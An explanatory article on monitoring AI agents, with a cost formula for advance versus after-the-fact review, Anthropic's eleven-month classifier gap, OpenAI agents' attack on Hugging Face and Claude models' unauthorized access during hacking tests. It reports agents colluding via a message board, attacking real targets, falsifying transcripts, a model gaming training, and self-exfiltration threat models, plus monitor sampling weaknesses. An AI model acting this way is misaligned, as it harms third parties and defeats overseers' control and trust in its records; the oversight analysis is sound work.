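| Editing code when the company keeps every earlier version | Months | Afterwards |
| Changing data for a training run that starts in a week | 7 days | Afterwards |
| Deleting files when backups last 24 hours | 24 hours | In advance |
| Sending confidential data outside the company | None | In advance |

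The company could also make an action easier to undo. If it kept backups for three days, it could leave the deletion to the daily review and still be able to restore the data. Similarly, in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. It had saved earlier versions of the model, so it returned to one from three days earlier and resumed training from there.

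Software has to classify an action before it happens, using only what is visible at that point, such as the type of tool call and the files or addresses involved. The classification can be wrong. For example, a file edit is easy to undo unless another program immediately acts on the new contents.

Checking in advance costs time and stops some harmless work. Suppose the company reviews everything afterwards anyway. Adding a check in advance is worthwhile if

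q · s · L > D + (1 − q) · f · F

Here q is the chance that the action is harmful, s is the share of harmful actions the check would stop, and L is the loss that a late review could not prevent. D is the loss from the delay, f is the share of harmless actions the check wrongly stops, and F is the loss from each wrong stop.

In the earlier example, one call in 100,000 is harmful, the check stops 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones, and each wrong stop costs $5 of someone's time. Waiting two seconds for the check costs a tenth of a cent. The right-hand side is then about 5.1 cents, so the check pays for itself if L is more than about $5,700. Publishing confidential data could easily cost more than that, while a bad edit that someone reverses the next day usually costs less.

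If the company checked all million calls in advance, it would wrongly stop about 10,000 a day, at a cost of $50,000, and its agents would wait a total of 556 hours. If only 2% of the calls needed a check in advance, those figures would fall to 200 calls, $1,000 and 11 hours.

The company can measure within days how long the check delays actions and how often it wrongly stops them. The chance that an action is harmful is much harder to estimate, because staff learn which alarms were right only after investigating them, much as hospitals have to wait for diagnoses. If harmful actions were ten times as common, a check would be worthwhile whenever a harmful action would cost more than about $570.

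Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its risk assessment, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from its own use of AI. For reversible threats, the argument as Mowshowitz summarizes it is that a model would have to think about its plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. He doubts this, partly because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehavior, and a serious plan might not stand out from it. The argument is strongest for the agent software whose output Anthropic checks in full, and much weaker where it checks one call in 500.

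One of the irreversible threats is a model that copies itself out of the company. Anthropic thinks it could probably prevent catastrophic harm from this too. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, or contain the harm if they did. The timing supports his concern, because the company has to depend on its blocking measures if the copying takes less time than the review.

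### Eleven months without a classifier

A check that blocks requests works only while it is switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human feedback vendors, which supply people to converse with models and rate the answers, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. In that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

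The traffic carried a label for internal use that turned off both the classifiers and the log of what they flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. The log for this traffic would have been empty whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it still had. The model flagged 62 of them, not counting deliberate tests of the safeguards, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. Large-scale misuse is therefore unlikely, but the search relied on another classifier, and nobody can count the transcripts it missed. Anthropic also reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. Mowshowitz objected that someone who lacks one crucial piece of information might need only one conversation.

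The gap led Anthropic to change its assessment of a period that was already over. In February 2026, it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, it raised that earlier rating to low. Its main worry was that the mistake made other undiscovered gaps more likely.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, but for a different reason. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had run one hacking challenge 122 times, deliberately giving the models internet access. In ten runs, models took unauthorized action against real targets. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

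What could have revealed the classifier gap sooner? A company could watch four signals for each source of traffic:

| Signal | What staff would have seen during the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The setting that turns the classifier on | Possibly "on", if they looked at the general setting | Shows a command, not whether anything is running |
| Number of exchanges flagged | Zero | Also zero if all requests are harmless |
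| Exchanges checked ÷ exchanges handled | 0% | A classifier can run and still judge badly |
| Share of dangerous test requests blocked | 0% | Test requests may take a different route from real ones |

The setting has the same defect as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island. The share of exchanges checked is the easiest to measure of the signals that would clearly have exposed this gap. The vendors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, none of which would have been counted as checked. But staff would have had to calculate the share for that traffic separately, because a high share across the whole company could have hidden the gap.

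Test requests are better still because they show whether the whole safeguard works. If a working classifier blocks 95% of them, three in a row would get through only once in 8,000 attempts, so staff could safely treat that as a fault. If they had sent three a day through the vendors' accounts, they would probably have discovered the gap on its first day. Requests from an engineer's account might have taken a route where the classifiers were on, and so shown nothing wrong.

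### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents left extensive records, but OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Most of the timeline comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

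| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 7–8 | OpenAI began test runs that launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another |
| July 8, evening | An agent started the main message board that the agents used to communicate. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages |
| July 11 | Agents began the attack. By the afternoon about 700 were taking part |
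| July 12, early | Many of the agents' runs ended |
| July 13 | Activity on the board dropped sharply toward the end of the day |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident |
| July 29 | Outside investigators began work at OpenAI |
| August 26 | The investigators published their findings |

It is unclear what stopped the attack, because Wijk and colleagues did not know why so many runs ended early on July 12. Two batches of agents that had started at different times stopped together, which suggests a common cause rather than a time limit on each run. Someone at OpenAI may have ended them, but the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

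The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. These covered most, but not all, of the relevant activity. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so even a complete record would have needed checking against other evidence. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

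A daily review could have warned OpenAI before the attack. If the review lagged by at most 26 hours, its result for the first messages would have been ready by about the end of July 9, more than a day before the attack began. Even if OpenAI had checked only 0.2% of the messages, it would have had an 86% chance of checking at least one of the first thousand. Someone would still have had to recognize a message between supposedly isolated agents as a serious problem and stop the runs.

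Once the attack was under way, a daily review would have been much less useful. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. With an average lag of 14 hours, the agents would have taken about 4,100 of these actions before a review. OpenAI could then have prevented the rest, but it could not have prevented the copying of any data or passwords the agents had already obtained.

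### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions described an offline simulation.

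The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The first search also missed an incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but left out others that belonged in the group. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude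 then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident had therefore been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. Neither the processing time nor the interval between reviews explains this lag. Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. An incident in a transcript outside the sample could go unnoticed indefinitely, and Anthropic found these incidents only because another company had reported one of its own. Casar's criticism is fair on the available evidence, although the wider search also shows that the records were good enough to identify the incidents.

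### What the companies changed and what outsiders could check

Anthropic paused its tests of hacking ability and resumed them with the real-time classifier in place. It extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously, and to end the run and alert a person if the model exceeds the permitted scope. These changes fit the sorting rule because an agent on the open internet can do irreversible harm in minutes.

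The company built a similar classifier for its riskier training environments and modified it so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Some of those environments were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After receiving the company's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

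Reviewers who work only from a company's report can test its reasoning and point out missing evidence, but they are unlikely to discover that a classifier was off if the people who wrote the report didn't know. In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March testing Anthropic's offline monitoring directly and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

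OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access to the transcripts themselves. They spent two days at its offices and raised questions about how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI invited them back twice. Before the last visit, they told the company that their set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a more comprehensive set.
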